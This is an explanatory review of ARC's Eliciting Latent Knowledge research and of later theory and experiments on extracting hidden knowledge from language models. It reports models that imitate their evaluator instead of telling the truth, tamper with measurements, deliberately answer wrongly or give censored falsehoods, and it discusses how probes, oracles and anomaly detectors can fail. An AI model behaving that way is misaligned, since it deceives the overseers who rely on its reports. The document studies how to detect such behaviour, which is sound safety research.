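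Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar." He also said that there had probably never been a time when he couldn't tell a story about how amplification would fail. He remembered discussing the translation example in about 2016, but had hoped that some version of amplification could handle it. By early 2018, he thought the approach needed more fundamental additions. The delay was partly because he had turned to applied work and partly because he hadn't yet worked out what a safe system would have to do.

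The rules of the game set a low bar for counting a failure story, but they don't help decide when to give up on the method it threatens. Christiano made that decision about amplification by judging whether it could be repaired. The rules also don't settle how far "plausible" extends. When a commenter asked about this, Christiano said he saw no need for a firm line, because the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less believable as the strategies improve.

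#### Unrealistic models

The AI systems in these stories run tidy procedures such as inference in a Bayes net, and real networks are unlikely to work that way. ARC defends simple test cases in general, and Christiano adds that he knows of no alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated. A complicated model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part.

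ARC accepts that an AI's messiness could change how large it can get before a method fails. In a deliberately crude example, a method that works for a Bayes net with up to 10<sup>9</sup> parameters might work for a messy AI with up to 10<sup>12</sup>, because most of the messy AI's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. That could help greatly in practice, though it wouldn't meet ARC's standard. ARC also acknowledges on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

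The players sometimes reject a story as unrealistic. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts video by simulating the world at the level of atoms, without any concepts people would recognise. He then noticed this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. However, he could repair the story by having the AI use approximations simpler than atoms but still foreign to people, and he judged that this version could probably happen.

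#### Can the breaker always win?

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He replied that the breaker has limits. If every algorithm seems bound to fail, he rechecks the failure stories. He may also add an explicit assumption about the world that makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. If the breaker still wins every time, he would try to combine the failures into one simple case that explains why alignment is so hard, and he would count that as a second kind of victory.

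In 2021, Christiano and colleagues wrote that if ELK has a fundamental difficulty, they didn't think anyone had produced a counterexample that cleanly captured it. The hard case in ARC's prize contest only combined the separate ways that proposals had failed. This is consistent with ELK being impossible in the worst case, but also with nobody having found the right idea yet.

### Choosing among imperfect strategies

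A developer who has to use some method needs to know which one is most likely to help. A participant in the prize contest later argued that researchers should rank proposals by how much each reduces the chance of misalignment. A reader of an early draft of the ELK report worried that if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, it may be much easier to predict "the human says the diamond is still there" than to translate. Penalties on complexity, computation time and the use of downstream variables might then all push training towards the human simulator.

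ARC agreed that this was plausible for complexity and, to a lesser extent, for computation time, but found it less plausible for its best penalties. It also admitted that its methodology was not well suited to most questions of this kind. Anyone who gives up on the worst case would need messier reasoning that draws on early experiments and uses ARC's strategies and counterexamples as one input.

ARC's best guess for someone who had to act with little preparation was to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails outside its training data has most likely learned to imitate people, and an imitator would raise only alarms that people would raise, so even a single alarm deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards the reporters for saying alarming things or for disagreeing with one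 another.

The extra reporters help more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten reporters has a 20% chance of being a direct translator. The chance that at least one is a translator is 89% if these chances are independent, but only 20% if whatever makes one reporter a simulator does the same to all of them. The draft reader worries about a shared cause of this kind. ARC itself expected that its measures would almost certainly fail for large enough models that run their own internal optimisation.

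### ARC's research since the contest

In December 2021, ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards either solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard. By late 2022 it was pursuing a different approach. Hilton (2024) wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that ARC still used the builder-breaker method but had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report.

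The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, applies the new approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, to the report's example of a diamond in a vault. Researchers would learn what normally leads the AI to predict that the camera will show a diamond, then flag any case in which it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as tampering. This resembles an idea in one of the report's appendices, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

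This requires a definition of a reason. ARC has looked for a definition in *heuristic arguments*, which are explanations less strict than proofs. A heuristic argument provides an estimate of what a computation will do, based on simplifying assumptions, such as that two parts of it are independent. The estimate changes when someone points out a connection between the parts.

More recently, ARC has focused on the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture about estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. The conjecture is that, for any network design, some such method does at least as well as running the network on sample inputs, on average over networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, reports a method that beats sampling for one simple kind of network. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and according to the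 overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to ELK, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that some facts about a network have no deeper explanation, and that ARC had no clear way to separate these from facts that could hide deception. At the time, ARC expected to accept some facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess, but it might then also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take only facts about the outside data as given. He called the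 new answers bolder and "more falsifiable". They remove an ambiguity Matolcsi had identified, but require ARC to explain much more.

Worst-case reasoning still shapes ARC's work. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, ARC would have no hope of analyzing the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record its structure as it forms. This far-fetched counterexample led to a specific change of plan, as the method's defenders would hope. But ARC has relaxed the worst-case standard for its first step, because the matching sampling principle concerns average networks rather than the worst one.

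Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presented ARC's work as a backup for that case. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. His 50% estimate for ELK in 2021 was about whether a solution exists and had no deadline, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

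He also wrote that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thought it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. This brings him closer to Turner on priorities, though he doubts that watching current methods fail will show anyone how to replace them. He described ARC's programme as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thought that if it was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

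## Proofs and experiments on which reporter training produces

ARC gave a theoretical argument that training could produce either reporter. Other researchers have since turned part of that argument into a theorem, and several groups have tried to extract hidden knowledge from real language models.

### A proof that correct labels are not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the reward that training maximises. An arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides, and an arrow into the reward shows something the reward depends on. People can't reward an answer for matching a fact they don't observe, so no arrow runs from such a fact to the reward.

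An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. If an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answer is also the truthful one. Rewarding true answers might therefore produce an honest agent, but it could instead produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. This is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator may also be a program or another model.

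The paper's example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Later it must judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

Suppose the engineer makes *learnable* mistakes, meaning that on some training code the model's best guess about the label differs from its best guess about the code. For example, the engineer might overlook a certain kind of bug 90% of the time. When the model recognises that kind of bug, answering "correct" is rewarded 90% of the time and answering "incorrect" 10% of the time. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if its behaviour is optimal under all the conditions it trains on, and they prove that every such agent is the simulator when the engineer's mistakes are learnable. If the engineer instead mislabels a random 10% of all the code, the true answer is still rewarded 90% of the time, so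 honesty stays optimal.

Now suppose the engineer never errs in training but would err on the subtle code. Rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the engineer then favour the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between capable agents, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the developers know, it may produce the simulator.

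This conclusion follows almost directly from its premise. A strategy that could produce any capable agent could produce a simulator if simulators count as capable, and the proof shows that they do, even when every label is right. Like one of ARC's counterexamples, the theorem shows that failure is possible but not how likely it is. It doesn't cover strategies that look inside the model, or that give developers some other reason to expect one capable agent over another, as ARC hoped its regularisers would. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, ruling out every strategy that depends only on behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which removes ontology mismatch from the problem.

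Real networks are not perfectly optimal either, so even the result about learnable mistakes doesn't settle what gradient descent will do with a given set of flawed labels.

### What a test must contain

An experiment can distinguish the two reporters only on cases where they would answer differently. The overseer (whoever supplies the training labels) must be wrong about these cases, while the model represents the correct answer internally. The model must also be able to predict the overseer's errors. Otherwise, training could not have produced a simulator, and a truthful result is weak evidence about which reporter training tends to produce. The experimenters also need a way to learn the truth without relying on the overseer.

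Training on labels with predictable errors tests whether a model resists a reward for imitation. With perfect labels, the reward favours neither reporter, so the experiment tests which way the model generalises. If people know all the answers, an experiment can show only that the model has the knowledge and that someone can read it out. It can't show whether the reporter is a direct translator or a simulator of well-informed people, because both need that knowledge.

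### Early tests

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, using correct labels from prompts without Bob. On Bob's prompts, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. The models could predict Bob's errors because they had learned to make them, and the researchers knew the correct answers because they had built the 12 datasets. But the probes' labels contained none of Bob's errors, so training did not reward a probe for imitating him.

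*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a setup closer to the SmartVault. Each of its four text datasets includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a model that predicts those measurements accurately. A detector has to find the examples in which the measurements all look good only because of tampering. The measurements serve as labels with predictable errors, and the datasets also record what really happened. The techniques the researchers tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement.

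Around the same time, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the student could outperform its teacher, a result they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. It attributes such gains to differences in the two models' knowledge. The teacher's labels contain many errors and the student is scored against the benchmark's true answers, so these gains are evidence that training on flawed labels need not produce a copy of the labeller.

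It is less clear how far the student could have predicted its teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that a simple kind of student inherits only the part of its teacher's errors that its own representation can express. Two teachers who look equally good can therefore produce students of different quality. A small model's scattered mistakes may be harder for the student to learn than a person's systematic ones.

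### Training on labels with known flaws

Students in weak-to-strong experiments avoid some but not all of their teachers' errors. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to remove the systematic errors by telling the model, with each training example, how fallible the evaluator is. When they use the model, they tell it that the evaluator is reliable.

In their arithmetic experiment, the model sees a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and says whether the answer is right. The reward depends on a number *s* that measures how much the evaluator likes agreement:

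| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | the larger of 1 and *s* | *s* |
| Model disagrees | 0 | 1 |

During training, *s* ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. When *s* is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than correcting it. If all values in the range are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that doesn't know *s* gains nothing by checking the sum.

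Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine times under each of three conditions. Without any description of the evaluator, the model agreed with 47.9% of wrong answers, almost the same as before training. With descriptions assigned at random, it agreed with 47.6%. With accurate descriptions, and an evaluator described at test time as having no preference for agreement, the rate fell to 21.6% and overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These last results are averages over six runs that learned to use the description and three that kept agreeing as before.

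This experiment meets all the conditions. The reward contained the evaluator's errors, the description made them predictable, and the correct answers could be checked by arithmetic. But the set-up made success easier, since the reward already favored correction over agreement in about half of the training range, and the model only had to extend that pattern. The method also needs people to describe accurately how they make mistakes, which is hardest for tampering that nobody has imagined. And a model could pass by simulating the strict evaluator in the description. That evaluator is always right about one-digit sums, but a strict human evaluator of the SmartVault footage could still be fooled.

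In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Even-handedness rose from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model without any of this training scored 82%. This task has no factual answer to elicit, so the experiment bears on ELK only indirectly.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the labelling errors came from people. The task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written, and language models are far better at it than humans. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in a prompt and got 53.8% right, barely better than guessing. A model prompted with these labels performed below its full ability. The correct answers were known from the blogs' records, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model imitated the annotators' particular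 mistakes or learned little from nearly random labels.

The alternative in that paper uses no human labels. It searches for a consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. This works only if the relevant concept is already natural to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance.

### Correct labels on easy cases

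ARC's baseline strategy is to train a reporter on scenes that people can judge and hope that it stays truthful on the rest. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this along with several methods that use no labels. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested on harder material.

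In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The researchers then added a sentence attributing a randomly chosen answer to a professor, which lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the researchers prompted the model to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and all but one family of methods tracked whether the statements were left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether they were true.

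The researchers conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, which often isn't truth. The professor's opinion is a good stand-in for a human belief that the model can predict, and the answer key gives the truth. But the professor never supplied the training labels, and the easy-to-hard method was a linear probe. Canavan and colleagues didn't test what happens when developers fine-tune a whole model on easy questions.

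On a 70-billion-parameter model, the same probe separated malicious from harmless computer commands with a score of 0.87, even though it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.67. No method was reliable across all the tests, and in real use nobody would have an answer key to reveal the failures.

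### Models that hide what they know

Most experimenters train a model to be dishonest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that were dishonest already. Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen3 often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. The researchers assembled 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. They took the facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another model.

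Over ten attempts at each question, the answers from the smaller of their two main models included 26% of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on honesty data about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the facts, so they must already have been in the model. The researchers also asked censored models to judge their own answers as if another model had written them, and this caught falsehoods almost as well as having an uncensored model judge the answers.

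Not every technique worked. Making the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked in earlier studies, lowered its honesty below the baseline. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything false worked for the larger model, but the smaller one reported falsehoods more often after true answers than after false ones. No technique removed every falsehood. Fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also made answers more truthful, so part of the gain may come from damaging the model's censorship rather than teaching it honesty.

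The developers' training rewarded false answers, and the models' output shows that they can predict what a censor wants. But the people who wrote the honesty data would not be fooled by false answers about Tiananmen Square. A reporter that imitated a well-informed person would have passed this test, so the test can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. It does show that honesty training on some subjects can bring out knowledge of other subjects that earlier training suppressed.

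Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reads the hidden answer from the model's activations. The method adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. For a multiple-choice question, let *x<sub>j</sub>* be the activations at the end of option *j*. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto computes

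w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x of the wrong options)

and then scores each option of a new question by the dot product of *x<sub>j</sub>* and *w*. The option with the highest score is the one the model "recognises".

Dingeto told eight models to answer questions wrongly. The method still found the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know. Guessing would give 0.25. Adding *w* to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, which suggests that the model uses this information when it answers.

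A simpler probe in the same study scored 0.985, but only because it was reading the answer the model was about to give. Its accuracy fell to chance when a control separated that answer from what the model believed. Dingeto warns that a model trained to obscure its recognition can defeat the better method too. The experiment shows that knowledge can be read out of a model. It leaves open which reporter people's labels would produce, because its labels came from answer keys, without an overseer's errors, and people know the answers to all the questions.

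### Models trained to read other models

ARC's reporter answers any question in ordinary language, which a probe can't do. The closest existing systems are *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, trained on about a million examples. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end chip or the equivalent, which is little enough compute for the approach to be competitive in ARC's sense.

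An oracle might do well without reading the target model's knowledge. It could reconstruct the text the target was processing and answer from its own knowledge. This is close to how ARC's human simulator works, since the simulator takes only the visible evidence from the predictor.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods of this kind. On six types of factual question, a trained reader of Llama 3's activations averaged 64%, as did the same model given only the text and the question. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On several tasks, answers based on the reconstruction were as accurate as the trained reader's.

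To find out whether the readers were reporting the target model's knowledge or their own, the researchers trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. Readers that had never seen the biographies scored zero on every attribute. The researchers then taught the biographies to the reader instead of the target. The reader gave the "right" answer to 12% to 45% of the questions, depending on the attribute, even though the target contained none of this information.

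This is the most careful control in these experiments for where an answer comes from. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had invented the facts, and the labels contained no overseer's errors. The control separates the target's knowledge from the reader's, which is slightly different from testing whether a reader imitates human judgment. The scores of zero may also overstate the problem. In a follow-up with more invented people, a simple probe fitted directly to the target's activations scored only 18% to 38%, so the facts may have been hard for any method to extract.

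*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data to make reconstruction less useful. The researchers split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the earlier part, and asked about the later part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, after adjustment for guessing. It still often invented details. On a task where it had to name a secret word, its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Requiring agreement filters out guesses but would not catch a simulator, which could give the same wrong answer every time.

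More training on the target can make an oracle worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then asked oracles to name the word. An oracle trained only on the original model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret word. The gap was smaller when the target models had learned to refuse questions about the word.

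Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. The word was present throughout training, so it never helped distinguish one example from another, which may be why the oracle learned to ignore it. Training had not rewarded the oracle for false answers or for imitating a person. The oracle is a third kind of reporter, distinct from ARC's direct translator and human simulator, that translates most things but omits the word the researchers wanted to know.
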